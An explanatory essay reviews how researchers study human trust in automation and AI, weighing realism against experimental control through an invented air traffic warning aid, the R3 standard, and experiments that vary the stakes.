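# Studying trust in AI with expert operators and real consequences: what realism gains and what control is lost

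## What do trust, ecological validity and experimental control mean?

Trust in automation is a topic in human factors, the field that studies how people work with technical systems. Researchers study when people let a machine act or decide for them, when they refuse, and whether they are right to. Early work dealt with industrial controllers and autopilots, and the research now also covers artificial intelligence (AI), such as software that drives cars or looks for fractures in X-ray images. Relying on a machine too much or too little can have serious consequences. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review whose definition of trust many later authors adopt, gives examples of both. When the automated navigation on the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Paper mill operators rejected automated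 controllers and so lost much of the benefit.

Most of the evidence comes from experiments, which tend to be similar. In *The Value of Measuring Trust in AI*, Benk, Tolmeijer and colleagues (2022) write that in AI research, paid online workers usually act as users in a single session, doing a simplified task with nothing at risk. Some researchers doubt they can learn much about pilots or reactor operators from such experiments, and call for studies with real operators, tools and consequences. Those studies are usually small and hard to control, so their findings are also open to doubt.

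Suppose a company builds a warning aid for air traffic controllers. It follows radar tracks and sounds an alert when two aircraft are about to pass too close to each other. Researchers test it twice. In the desktop test, sixty students direct simulated aircraft on ordinary computers for an hour. In the workplace test, twelve licensed controllers use the aid at their own consoles, with live traffic, for three months.

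### Trust, reliance and compliance

Lee and See define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent (a person or a machine) will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and that person is vulnerable. A controller who could check every alert at a glance would face no uncertainty, and a student who loses nothing when two dots collide on a screen is hardly vulnerable. It is therefore debatable whether the student trusts the aid at all in this sense.

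Reliance is the behaviour of letting a system act or decide. Lee and See use a model from social psychology in which beliefs about the machine shape trust, which is an attitude. That attitude shapes an intention, which leads to action if circumstances allow. Often they don't, as when an operator trusts the automation and means to use it but has no time to switch it on. An overloaded operator may also leave a job to a system that he distrusts because he has no attention to spare for it.

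Researchers distinguish two kinds of behaviour in response to systems that give warnings. Compliance means following the system's prompts, as when the controller turns an aircraft because the alert has sounded. Reliance means treating the absence of an alert as a sign that there is no conflict, as when the controller stops searching for conflicts herself. The two can change separately, because false alerts give her a reason to stop complying, while missed conflicts give her a reason to stop relying. In some experiments, however, false alerts weakened reliance as well. *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* points out that both terms describe only observable behaviour and imply no particular psychological cause, so the behaviour may or may not reflect trust.

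### Calibration

Calibration is the match between how far people trust a system and how reliable it is. If 80 of every 100 alerts from the aid are genuine, a controller who expects about 80 to be genuine is well calibrated. One who expects 98 overtrusts the aid and will turn aircraft that were in no danger. One who expects 30 distrusts it and may dismiss a genuine alert. The right amount of trust depends on how reliable the aid is. If a software update raised the share of genuine alerts to 98 in 100, the controller who overtrusted the aid would become well calibrated without changing her expectations.

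Good calibration does not guarantee good work, though. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report by an expert committee of the US National Academies, cites conflicting results and an explanation for them, which is that calibration makes no difference when the person and the machine succeed and fail on the same cases. If the aid misses the same conflicts the controller would miss, knowing how often it fails will not help her catch them.

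### How researchers measure trust

Trust is an attitude, so researchers cannot observe it directly and have to measure something else in its place. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021) reviews these substitute measures and sorts them into self-report, behaviour and physiology.

Self-report mostly means questionnaires. A single question can be enough, such as "How much did you trust the automatic controller of the steam pump?" from a 1994 experiment with a simulated plant. The most widely used full questionnaire dates from 2000 and has twelve statements, which people rate from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Some are positive ("The system is dependable") and five are negative ("I am wary of the system"). The researcher reverses the ratings of the negative statements, then averages all twelve into a trust score.

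McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025) tested this questionnaire in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*. In their first study, 270 people recruited online each read a short story about a self-driving car, a shopping assistant or a medical app that had performed either well or badly. Trust scores for all three systems were much higher among people who read the good stories, so the questionnaire does register differences in reliability. The scores also predicted whether people said they would use the system. But the participants only read about the systems and stated their intentions, so this study doesn't show how a score of 5.5 relates to what a controller does on a busy night shift. Benk and colleagues also ask what a 5 on such a scale means, and whether the step from 4 to 5 equals the step from 5 to 6. The problem is most serious for calibration, because a trust score of 5.5 out of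 7 and an aid that is right 80 times in 100 are not measured in the same units. A researcher who wants to compare trust with reliability has to collect something comparable, such as the controller's own estimate of how many alerts are genuine.

Behavioural measures avoid the scale and bring their own trouble. *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* has a simple pair of formulas, which carry over to the invented aid:

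- compliance = alerts on which the person acted ÷ all alerts
- reliance = silent cases that the person left alone ⁠÷ all silent cases

Suppose the aid in the desktop test sounds an alert for 50 pairs of aircraft and stays silent for 150. A student who turns an aircraft in 45 of the 50 alerted pairs has a compliance of 90%. If she leaves 120 of the 150 silent pairs alone, her reliance is 80%. But she may have spotted many of the conflicts in the alerted pairs herself. If she turns an aircraft in 30 of 50 matching pairs (60%) without the aid, the alerts account for only 30 of the 90 percentage points of compliance.

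That comparison is easy to arrange in a desktop experiment but not at work. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, examined the radar tracks around 497 conflict alerts at five control facilities and found that controllers often responded before the alert came. If a controller has already turned the aircraft, that response can't be counted as either complying with the alert or ignoring it.

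Physiological measures include eye tracking, heart rate and the sweat response of the skin. Eye tracking has the best record. People who look more often and for longer at the part of the display where the automation operates presumably trust it less. This inference holds only if they have no other reason to look there, and a controller's job requires looking at the radar picture all day. Heart rate and sweating rise with any kind of stress or effort, and Kohn and colleagues advise against using them as the main measure. They also report that questionnaires and behaviour correlate, but not closely, and recommend collecting both.

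### Internal, external and ecological validity

Experimental control is the researcher's power to fix conditions, vary one factor and assign people to conditions at random. In the desktop test, the researchers can randomly give thirty students an aid whose alerts are genuine 95% of the time and the other thirty an aid whose alerts are genuine 60% of the time, and show everyone the same traffic. If the groups then differ in compliance by more than chance would produce, the accuracy of the alerts is the obvious explanation, because little else differed. A study's internal validity is how safely researchers can attribute its result to the factor they varied.

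External validity is how far the result holds for other people, tasks and settings. The students' result might also hold for controllers or for nurses with bedside alarms, or it might hold only for students at desktops, and we cannot tell which from the experiment alone.

Ecological validity is how well the people, tasks, tools and setting of a study represent the situation that its conclusions are about. Some authors treat it as the same thing as external validity, which is whether a study's results hold for other people and settings. The workplace test represents the work of its twelve controllers about as well as any study could, but its findings may not hold at another control centre, where procedures differ. Ecological validity also depends on which conclusion is being drawn. The same test would represent the situation rather badly if the conclusion were about trainees in their first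 week.

### What Brunswik meant

The psychologist Egon Brunswik introduced the term "ecological validity" in the 1940s for the correlation between a cue that reaches the senses and the fact in the environment that the cue points to, which is a separate matter from realism. In his sense, the ecological validity of an alert is how closely alerts correlate with actual conflicts. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms on Air Traffic Controllers' Situation Awareness* (Diack, Blundell and Li, 2024) describes a control system in West African upper airspace that produced 315 short-term conflict alerts in eleven months. Experienced controllers reviewed them and judged 313 to be false, most of them because the system mistook a single aircraft for two. A study of trust in these alerts, run in that control room, would be highly realistic, but the alerts would have very low ecological validity in Brunswik's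 sense.

Brunswik used the term "representative design" for what people now mean by ecological validity. He argued that researchers who want to generalise should sample situations as carefully as they sample people, from a population of situations they have specified beforehand. For the warning aid, this would mean drawing traffic from the record of what controllers actually face, including quiet nights, instead of composing an hour packed with conflicts.

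Later authors conflated the two ideas, and "ecological validity" came to mean resemblance to real life. Kihlstrom (2021), in *Ecological Validity and “Ecological Validity”*, credits the psychologist Martin Orne with adapting the term to ask whether findings hold outside the laboratory. He considers both uses legitimate because, he argues, an experiment's validity depends on the validity of its cues. This reconciliation helps only researchers who have worked out which cues matter.

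Holleman, Hooge and colleagues (2020), in *The 'Real-World Approach' and Its Problems*, are more critical of how researchers use the term "ecological validity". They argue that researchers seldom define it or explain how they judged a study by it, so one can call an experiment ecologically valid while another dismisses it, and neither can show the other to be wrong. Words like "natural" and "complex" don't settle such disagreements. They give the example of Edward Thorndike, who studied learning at the end of the nineteenth century in cats that had to escape from a box. Wesley Mills objected that cats in small enclosures could not act naturally. Thorndike replied that Mills had called the boxes unnatural without naming a concrete fault in them.

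Holleman and colleagues recommend describing the specific context rather than calling it the "real world". For example, they would have researchers who recorded how often two people looked at each other while baking a cake together write about attention during cake-baking rather than "real-world interaction". By that standard, the workplace test studies controllers at one centre, using one aid, over one three-month period of traffic. Describing the people, tasks, tools and setting, and naming the situation to compare them with, answers much of the criticism. But there is still no formula for combining these four features, and two careful readers could disagree about whether students on a real console are more or less realistic than controllers on a laptop.

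### Why realism tends to cost control

The desktop test can show whether less accurate alerts make people comply less when everything else stays the same. The workplace test can show how these controllers use this aid on the job, but neither finding can substitute for the other.

Each step that makes the desktop test more realistic also takes something away, so added realism alone won't make it answer both questions. Licensed controllers are scarcer than students, so samples are small and harder to analyse statistically, and the controllers bring years of habits formed on other alerts. At a working console, colleagues speak up, other alarms sound, and procedures dictate some of the responses. With live traffic, researchers cannot stage a conflict, show two people the same one, or give a randomly chosen half of the controllers a deliberately bad aid. They have to wait for events to occur,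 and only two genuine alerts occurred in the eleven months that Diack and colleagues covered, too few to show how controllers treat a genuine alert.

The study by Wickens and colleagues shows both what a study gains from realism and what it loses in control. Of the alerts in their records, 47% were false, yet the facilities with more false alerts did not have more missing or late responses to true alerts. The study therefore found no sign of a "cry wolf" effect, in which people who have heard too many false alarms ignore true ones or respond to them late. This evidence comes from working controllers, for whom the effect is a serious concern, and an experiment with students could not replace it. But no researcher assigned the false alert rates to the facilities. Those with many false alerts may also have differed in traffic or staffing, and such a difference could have hidden an effect. A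 desktop experiment would remove that doubt, but it would also remove the controllers' habit of seeing conflicts before the alert sounds, which may be why the false alerts did so little harm.

Realism and control are not strict opposites, so a study can have little of either. Suppose researchers let a dozen students choose between an accurate and an inaccurate version of the aid on their phones, and the accurate version happens to come with easier traffic. The setting is nothing like a control room, and if the groups differ, the cause could be the accuracy, the traffic or the kind of student who picks each version. A better study can also increase realism or control while losing little of the other. For example, licensed controllers could handle recorded traffic in a training simulator while researchers randomly assign each of them a version of the aid. The study would have real operators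 and something close to their real tools, but no aircraft would be in danger.

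## Why do researchers ask for real operators, real tools and real consequences?

Researchers who work with fighter pilots call realistic trust studies R3, for real operators, real tools and real consequences. In *Make Automation G.R.E.A.T (Again)*, a 2022 paper from the French Air Warfare Center and the company Thales, Donnot, Hauret and colleagues consider such studies the most relevant for trust in military aviation. Their operators are fighter pilots, their tool is the Rafale fighter aircraft, and the consequences arise in a tactical environment. "Tactical environment" is the vaguest of these terms, since it could mean a training flight or a war.

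Donnot and colleagues cite an earlier use of the label by Lyons and colleagues (2018), who wrote about American pilots' trust in future aircraft systems and noted that little fieldwork of this kind existed. Donnot and colleagues recommended doing more of it, though their own experiment put operational pilots in a simulated combat mission, where a mistake could not kill anyone.

### Scoring the three demands separately

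A study can have real operators without real consequences, or a real tool without real operators, so each demand needs its own scale. For tools, the rubric below follows *A taxonomy of AI experiments* (Alekseev and Strobel, 2026), which sorts experiments by the AI in them. It first separates experiments where the AI exists only as a label, as when participants read a story about a company that uses "an algorithm", from those with a working system. It then separates systems built only for the study from those with a use outside research. Participants may encounter the second kind either in a controlled environment or in the place where people normally use it.

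| Score | Operators | Tools | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | People with no background in the work | "AI" as a word in a story or description | None; everyone gets the same fee |
| 1 | Students or trainees in the field | A system that researchers built or faked for the study | Points, or a small bonus for good decisions |
| 2 | Qualified people with little experience, or experts from a neighbouring job | A system meant for real use, tried in a laboratory or simulator | A loss or gain that participants clearly feel but that ends with the study |
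| 3 | People qualified and experienced in the work | The system in its normal place of use | Injury, harm to a client, damage to a career or other outcomes that matter outside the study |

The desktop test of the invented warning aid gets 0 for operators, 2 for tools and 0 for consequences. The workplace test gets 3 on every scale. Licensed controllers who handle recorded traffic in a training simulator get 3 for operators, 2 for tools and 0 for consequences. The scores are ranks, so they shouldn't be added up, and a high score for operators can't make up for a low score for consequences in a study of how people behave when they are afraid.

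Scoring operators, tools and consequences separately also shows weaknesses that the R3 label can hide. Lyons and colleagues interviewed 166 fighter pilots about a collision-avoidance system and a robotic wingman, and counted both systems as meeting R3. The study scores 3 for operators, but 0 for tools because the pilots judged the systems from written descriptions, and their answers had no real consequences.

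The table leaves out two things that affect behaviour. One is the task, because a real operator with a real tool can still spend the session on something he never does at work. The other is whether participants know they are being studied, which the economist John List (2026), in *Don't Give Up on Lab Experiments*, treats as a basic feature of any experiment. People who know this give more weight to what an observer would think. A controller who knows that researchers are logging her responses may follow alerts more dutifully than she did before the study, even with live traffic on her screen.

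### Trust needs something to lose

Researchers ask for real consequences because Lee and See's definition of trust includes vulnerability. If a participant has nothing to lose, her questionnaire rating may measure something other than trust, such as her guess at how often the system is right. Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, make this criticism of studies that attach no consequences to trusting too much or too little. People in such studies may rely on a system and rate it highly regardless of its quality, so it is hard to argue that they showed trust at all.

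This is a good argument for having some stakes, but a weaker one for studying trust in fighter aircraft. The definition requires vulnerability but sets no minimum, so an online worker who could lose a two-dollar bonus by following bad advice is slightly vulnerable and meets it. The case for higher stakes depends on the claim that trust under a large risk differs from trust under a small one, which only experiments that vary the stakes can test.

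The argument also applies more directly to trust than to reliance. A student who accepts an AI's answer has relied on it even if she had nothing to lose. Her behaviour may not predict what someone with a lot to lose would do, but that is a question of external validity, which the definition of trust doesn't settle.

### What experts bring

Experts can do things with advice that novices can't. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, review studies of appropriate reliance, which means accepting an AI's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. One of the measures they describe, relative self-reliance, uses only the cases in which a person first gave the right answer and then received wrong advice:

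- relative self-reliance = such cases in which the person kept the right answer ÷ all such cases

Suppose an AI names the disease in 100 photographs of skin and gets 20 wrong. A dermatologist might have named 16 of those 20 correctly by herself, and if she keeps her answer in 12 of those 16, her score is 75%. A lay participant might have named four correctly, mostly by luck, and if he keeps three of those answers, his score is also 75%. His score is based on only those four cases and leaves out the other 16, where he had no correct answer to keep and his lack of knowledge matters most.

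Experts also have working habits. In the records that Wickens and colleagues studied, air traffic controllers often turned an aircraft before the alert sounded, which a student with an hour's practice is unlikely to manage.

Turchi, Mikhaylova and colleagues (2025), in *Ecological Validity Missing in AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Research*, discovered such habits by accident. They had built an AI that classifies photographs of mouth sores as cancer, ulcers or injuries, and wanted to compare two screen designs. One showed all the information at once and the other revealed it step by step. Ten dental specialists diagnosed a series of images with both. One senior clinician objected, "We don't actually work this way," and explained that when seeing a patient they would also consider braces, smoking and age. Participants also said they would consult an AI occasionally, mainly on difficult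 cases, whereas the study gave them one case after another.

That last complaint matters for all research on overreliance. Turchi and colleagues take up an earlier suggestion that an uninterrupted run of cases makes people complacent, which would mean that some of the overreliance researchers observe comes from the design of their studies. Their results can't confirm this. The step-by-step screen raised the average weight that participants gave to the AI's advice from 0.10 to 0.14, where 0 means ignoring the advice, but with ten people that difference could easily be chance. The interviews are more useful than the numbers because the participants noticed that the patient was missing, which a crowd worker would not have done.

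The study also shows that recruiting experts is not enough, because the problem was its task. Its specialists score 2 or 3 on the rubric, depending on their years of practice. The AI scores 2 because Turchi and colleagues developed it for places with few specialists.

Some evidence counts against putting so much weight on who takes part. List reports an analysis by Holzmeister and colleagues (2024), which drew on 86 meta-scientific studies and found that effect sizes varied more with study design and statistical analysis than with the population studied. If that holds for trust research, a team with a limited budget might do better to improve the task than to pay professional pilots to take part. But the analysis covers behavioural research in general, and the gap between a student and a reactor operator may well be wider than the gaps between the populations it compared.

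### What working tools bring

Operators of a tool already in service have trained on it, heard colleagues complain about it and learnt where it goes wrong. Most of the false alerts that Diack and colleagues describe had the same cause, a single aircraft mistaken for two. A researcher inventing an unreliable alert would probably have distributed the errors at random, so participants could not have learnt to recognise a false alert by its cause.

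Researchers who build a system for a study choose its errors, and sometimes give it none. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) had 157 online participants play students planning their courses with a human adviser. In some versions the adviser overlooked an invalid course, and in some of these an AI caught the mistake. The mistakes lowered trust in the adviser, but catching them did not raise trust in the AI. The AI was right every time it stepped in, which Kim and colleagues concede may help explain why trust in it barely changed.

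A mock-up may be good enough for some purposes. Alekseev and Strobel mention a 2022 review by Chugunova and Sele, who noticed that in many experiments the details of the AI affected people less than the mere idea of dealing with a machine instead of a person. That could be true of first reactions to a machine, but it can't be true of calibration, because calibrated trust matches a system's reliability and a label has no reliability to match.

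Researchers have less control when they use a real tool. Alekseev and Strobel rank experiments with a real system in its normal setting first for naturalness and last for control over the algorithm.

### How far practice falls short

Most published experiments on reliance would score low on the rubric. Raees and Papangelis found 22 studies, most published between 2023 and 2025, that measured appropriate reliance on AI through what people did. Twenty of the 22 used lay people or crowd workers, who do small online jobs for pay. The studies had plenty of participants, about 309 on average. In 45% of the studies, the task was unrelated to the participants' expertise, and in seven the researchers simulated the AI. About half of the papers acknowledge the limits of using lay people or giving participants tasks outside their expertise.

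An earlier count by Mehrotra and colleagues covers research on appropriate trust from 2012 to mid-2022. Of 46 user studies, 31 recruited non-experts. The driving studies all used licensed drivers, and only three studies outside driving recruited experts. Twenty-one studies represented risk with points that participants could win or lose, and ten with bonuses for good performance. Only one study gave participants a task that was itself risky, which was taking apart electric vehicle batteries for recycling.

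The two reviews selected papers by different rules, so the rise from 67% to 91% in the share of studies with non-experts is not evidence that practice has got worse. Raees and Papangelis also considered only quantitative studies of decisions made with AI, so they would have screened out an interview study with twelve pilots. Most of the papers they selected come from computing venues. Their count therefore describes the mainstream of one research community and leaves out much of the older work on automation in cockpits and control rooms.

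As for tools, Alekseev and Strobel cite two earlier reviews that noted how many experiments use vignettes, short written scenarios that mention an AI without giving participants one to use. McGrath and colleagues' study, in which participants read about a self-driving car and then rated their trust in it, would score 0 for both tools and consequences.

Researchers often state these limits themselves. Kim and colleagues recruited participants for their advising study through Prolific, a website that finds people for research, and paid each $4.50 for about 17 minutes. They call the study a controlled proxy setting and do not treat it as an estimate of how strong the effects would be where safety is at stake. In a second experiment, Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) asked 166 people to imagine having an ultrasound scan for a blood clot in the leg and to judge the technician in a video. They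 note that none of their participants were actual patients or advisees with something to lose.

Both experiments were about the trust of people who depend on an expert and can't check the expert's work, so neither needed doctors or professional advisers as participants. The real "operators" would have been patients waiting for their own scans. A lay sample therefore counts against a study only if its conclusions are about professionals, and the figure of 20 out of 22 doesn't measure how often they were.

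### Mook's defence of artificial experiments

Kim and colleagues also say they chose course planning because students care enough about it for trust to matter, but the stakes are moderate. This avoids complications that medicine or finance would bring and makes the mechanism easier to isolate.

The psychologist Douglas Mook made the general case for artificial laboratory experiments in *In Defense of External Invalidity* (1983). He argues that an experiment may be meant to test a theory, not to generalise from the laboratory to the world, and that critics who complain that a laboratory is unlike the world often miss this. The theory predicts what people will do under certain conditions, and the laboratory provides those conditions. If people do something else, the result counts against the theory, however odd the conditions were.

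Mook adds that an artificial result can be interesting because it shows what people are able to do, even if they rarely do it. Artificiality can even make a conclusion stronger. Suppose participants in a quiet room, with plenty of time, follow a machine's advice against what they can see for themselves, a few minutes after watching the machine fail. Nothing in the room pushed them to defer, so the tendency must be fairly robust. A laboratory can also create situations that don't exist anywhere else, such as an alert system that is wrong exactly 40% of the time.

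Chow (1987), in *Science, Ecological Validity and Experimentation*, argues that realism can weaken a test, because the more a new observation resembles the original one, the more likely it is that both competing explanations fit it. In his example, a driver sees a wet motorway and concludes that it has rained, while a passenger thinks that someone has washed the road. They could check the streets of a nearby town, which closely resemble the motorway, but someone might have washed those too. The leaves at the top of a ten-metre tree look nothing like a road, but they are better evidence because rain wets treetops and road cleaners don't.

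An artificial experiment can separate explanations of trust that are hard to tell apart in a real workplace. Suppose one researcher thinks that controllers keep a rough tally of false alerts and comply less as it grows, while another thinks that a single memorable false alert is what reduces compliance. Both expect compliance to fall after a bad month in a working control room, because a month with many false alerts is also more likely to include a memorable one. A year of observation might therefore not show which explanation is right. An experimenter could test them by giving one group of students twenty forgettable false alerts and another group a single memorable one, even though the session would not resemble a real working day.

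Other defenders of the laboratory question whether realism makes results generalise. Berkowitz and Donnerstein, in *External validity is more than skin deep* (1982), argue that generalisation depends more on the meaning participants give to the situation than on how closely it resembles ordinary life. For example, a student who badly wants to do well may feel that more is at stake than a pilot does in his tenth routine simulator session of the year. Banaji and Crowder, in *The Bankruptcy of Everyday Memory* (1989), criticise the fashion for studying memory in natural settings, arguing that realistic methods do not ensure that findings generalise. The workplace test has the same weakness, despite its perfect score.

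How often laboratory results hold in the field varies by research area. In a comparison by Mitchell (2012), quoted in Replication Index's *Social-Psychology Textbook Audit* (2019), laboratory results from industrial and organisational psychology, which studies people at work, predicted field results most reliably. Effects from social psychology were the most likely to reverse direction in the field. Large effects held up better than small and medium ones. Research on trust in automation also studies people at work but takes much of its theory from social psychology, so Mitchell's comparison is a reason to check each finding rather than dismiss them all.

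### Which trust questions the defence covers

Mook's defence covers questions about whether something can happen and why. Examples are whether an explanation can lead people to accept wrong advice, and whether false alerts can make people rely less on an aid's silence as well as comply less with its warnings. If students show such an effect in a well-run experiment, it can happen, and a theory that rules it out is wrong.

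Questions about how much or how often require data from the operators themselves. An aviation authority that wants to know how many genuine alerts controllers will miss if 40% of alerts are false has to study controllers, because no theory of trust is precise enough to predict that number from student data. List insists on this point, although he supports laboratory experiments. If a laboratory game shows that making generosity 1% cheaper raises giving by 2.5%, a government still can't infer what a tax break on donations would do. In his view, laboratory and field experiments measure different quantities, so it is a mistake to treat their results as rival estimates of the same one.

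The defence doesn't cover explanations of particular events either. Inbar (2020), in *Unjustified generalization*, discusses stereotype threat, the idea that people do worse on a test when they have a negative stereotype about their group in mind. Some researchers cited it to the US Supreme Court as a reason grades and test scores often underestimate students from certain minority groups. Inbar replies that laboratory demonstrations can't by themselves explain achievement gaps outside the laboratory. Similarly, an experiment in which students learn to ignore false alarms can't show that a crew ignored a real alarm because of earlier false ones. It shows that the explanation is possible, but investigators would still have to rule out fatigue, workload or a broken loudspeaker.

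The two experiments by Kim and colleagues show how hard it is to predict which results will hold in a different setting. In both, a mistake lowered people's ratings of the human expert, but the way the AI was used affected ratings only in the medical experiment. Participants in that experiment rated the technician's expertise at 5.7 out of 7 when an AI monitored the scan automatically and at 4.6 when the technician worked without AI. The corresponding ratings for the academic adviser were 5.7 and 5.9, too close to tell apart. Both experiments used online participants and scripted scenes, so a change of story and format was enough to make the effect of AI use appear in one and not the other. Kim and colleagues rightly don't attribute this to the higher medical stakes, since much else differed between the experiments.

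A more basic difficulty is that a laboratory study of trust may not test the theory it is meant to test. Bardsley (2010), in *Sociality and external validity in experimental economics*, criticises economists who think they needn't worry about external validity as long as an experiment closely follows a theoretical model. He argues that they mistake the model for the theory and may study a different phenomenon from the one the theory is about. Mook's defence works only if the laboratory provides the conditions that the theory specifies, and in Lee and See's account of trust those conditions include vulnerability. If participants have nothing to lose, the experiment hasn't created the situation that the theory describes, so a surprising result isn't evidence against the theory.

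Using students and mock-ups doesn't raise this problem, because the definition of trust doesn't require a licence or a commercial product. Researchers can test a theory without expert operators or working systems, unless it is specifically about expertise or about tools with a history. Otherwise, they need both only to apply the results to a cockpit or a control room. The test itself does require consequences for the participants. A bonus for good decisions may be enough, but a story about someone else's self-driving car is not.

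## Do people trust a machine differently when something is at stake?

Lee and See's definition makes vulnerability part of trust, but it doesn't predict what happens as the stakes rise. People might defer to a machine because they are afraid of being wrong on their own, or check it more carefully because its mistakes would hurt them more. Few researchers have varied the stakes while keeping the task the same. Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026), in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, reviewed six studies and found that in several the risk existed only in how researchers described the task. In the experiments that do vary the stakes, higher stakes tend to make people slower, seldom change how much trust they report, and sometimes lead them to follow more bad advice.

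### Stakes in a story

The easiest way to raise the stakes is to tell participants that mistakes would be serious. Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, asked 364 online participants to imagine being either military operators looking for security risks or social media moderators protecting children from harmful images. Each participant watched an AI classify 14 images. Some saw no mistakes. The others saw one false alarm, which came first, last or at a random point. In a separate test, 117 people had judged which false alarms were severe. At the end, participants rated their trust in the AI from 1 to 5.

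Average trust was 3.03 in the groups assigned severe errors and 3.27 in those assigned mild ones. It was lowest, at 2.72, when a severe error came last, compared with 3.35 when a mild error came last. "It 'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one," one participant wrote.

The comparison between the military and social media settings is more informative about stakes, but the evidence is weaker. Average trust did not differ significantly between the two. Freel and colleagues argue that severe late errors did more damage in the military setting, because comparisons between individual groups reached significance only there. After a severe late error, trust was 0.85 points lower than in the no-error group in the military setting and 0.55 points lower in the social media setting. With about 23 people in each of the 16 groups, this difference could easily be chance, and the overall analysis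 found no significant interaction involving the setting. The study therefore shows that the severity of a mistake affects trust, but it does not show that people trust differently when more is at stake.

Participants face no real consequences when the stakes exist only in a story. The main result here was also only a rating, so it is unclear whether people would have stopped following the AI. The two settings also differed in more than their stakes. They used different images, and people may have opinions about military AI that have nothing to do with danger.

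Two older experiments with cover stories seem to conflict. Perkins and colleagues (2010) found that people relied less on a route planner when the story included more driving hazards. Lyons and Stokes (2012) found that people relied more on an automated tool than on a human adviser when the story included a high risk of attack. But in that high-risk version, the human adviser always contradicted the record of earlier attacks, so people had a good reason to prefer the tool.

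### Money and deadlines

Money gives participants something of their own to lose. *Higher Stakes, Healthier Trust?* (Johnson, 2025) combined money with a story. Online participants learnt to diagnose an invented bone disease in X-rays of virtual animals called Blockies. An animal was sick if it had at least two of four symptoms, such as a strongly bent spine. Participants diagnosed 40 X-rays alone, then the same 40 in a different order with recommendations from an AI. The AI, a real image classifier, classified 28 of the 40 correctly.

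Johnson analysed results from 52 people. The 24 in the low-stakes group read that the disease was mild and could earn a bonus of up to £1.50. The 28 in the high-stakes group read that the disease was life-threatening and that treatment severely distressed misdiagnosed animals. They saw reminders of this as they worked, and their bonus could reach £4.50.

The main outcome was a score for "healthy distrust", which uses only the cases that the AI got wrong:

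- healthy distrust = wrong AI diagnoses that the participant rejected ÷ all wrong AI diagnoses

A participant who rejected 3 of the 12 wrong diagnoses would score 25%. The score measures reliance, despite its name. Both rounds used the same X-rays, so Johnson could also count how many of those 12 animals each participant had diagnosed correctly without the AI. Scores fell in both groups once the AI gave its recommendations.

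The high-stakes group showed significantly less healthy distrust than the other group (r = 0.27, a modest effect), the opposite of what Johnson had predicted. However, it took longer over decisions with the AI, by a little under half a standard deviation. The two groups were about equally accurate overall, and both reported a median trust in the AI of 3.75 out of 5.

The high-stakes group may not have felt that much more was at stake. Both groups rated the importance of accuracy at a median of 5 out of 5, so the longer decision times are the only sign that the manipulation worked. The bonus also started at different levels of accuracy, 60% in the low-stakes group and 75% in the high-stakes group. Someone who accepted every recommendation would have been right 70% of the time, which earned part of the bonus in the low-stakes group and nothing in the high-stakes group. The high-stakes group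 therefore had less reason to agree blindly, yet it accepted more of the AI's mistakes. The different thresholds make this result more surprising, but they also mean that the size of the reward was not the only financial difference between the groups.

In a larger experiment, people also took more time but did not use advice better. In a University of Washington dissertation, *Improving Experimental Methods to Capture Real-World Human-AI Perceptions and Interactions* (2025), Nikita Haduong argues that laboratory studies leave out performance pressure, which is common where people use AI at work. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Haduong and Smith (2024) created such pressure in a task with no natural stakes. They asked 302 online workers to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. For each review, participants gave a first answer, saw the AI's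 advice and then gave a final answer. The advice was wrong for half of the reviews.

Each participant judged eight reviews under each of three payment rules, in random order. Under the first, a correct answer earned $0.50. Under the second, a wrong answer also cost $0.80. Under the third, a correct answer earned $0.50 only if it came within 30 seconds.

The threat of losing money made people spend 40% longer on their first answer and 10% longer on the advice, but it did not make them consistently better at telling good advice from bad. Relative self-reliance, the share of correct first answers that people kept when the AI contradicted them, fell by 6% among those who saw the advice without an explanation and by 8% among those who also read one written by ChatGPT. A third group saw the words that had influenced the AI highlighted in the review. Their self-reliance held steady, and they became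 better at switching to correct advice.

The deadline did more harm, especially among people who read the ChatGPT explanations. One participant reported simply going along with the AI on the timed reviews. Participants took only about 20 of their 30 seconds, so the harm seems to have come from feeling rushed rather than from a lack of time.

Experiments can impose only small financial losses. People judge these reviews correctly about 55% of the time. At that accuracy, a participant would lose an average of 8.5 cents per review under the penalty rule (0.55 × $0.50 − 0.45 × $0.80), or 68 cents over eight reviews. Haduong and Smith also topped up the pay of anyone who earned less than $20 an hour. An air traffic controller who misses a conflict has no such guarantee. Bonuses and penalties also don't reproduce harm to other people or the prospect of having to explain a mistake to colleagues.

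### Virtual danger and a staged fire

Virtual reality can make people feel that they are in physical danger while they stand safely in a laboratory. Hoesterey and Onnasch developed a testbed that does this with height. Participants wear a headset that places them in a virtual capsule, either half a metre or 70 metres above the ground. They have to walk out along a ramp to repair equipment, but first they must diagnose the state of the atmosphere from instrument readings and coat the ramp with the right alloy. If they choose wrongly, the ramp cracks, and anyone who doesn't get back in time falls for a second and a half before the scene fades to white.

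In one experiment with this testbed, 65 volunteers did the task at both heights. An automated aid gave 34 of them a full diagnosis and named the ingredients of the alloy. The other 31 had a simpler aid that only narrowed down the possible diagnoses. Both aids were always right, but participants heard only that theirs was very reliable and that they should always check it.

People considered the ramp riskier at 70 metres than near the ground, but they did not rate their trust in the aid any differently. However, those who received a full diagnosis checked more of the instruments at 70 metres and tended to take longer to decide. They still checked fewer than the people with the simpler aid, who needed the readings to finish the diagnosis. The gap in checking between the groups was 0.94 standard deviations near the ground and 0.69 at 70 metres.

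The danger was still virtual, and participants found it less frightening as the session went on. Because the aids never failed, the experiment can't show whether the additional checks would have helped people at 70 metres notice a mistake. The researchers also excluded three people for ignoring an instruction, but these people never checked the aid at all, so excluding them removed the participants who relied on it most.

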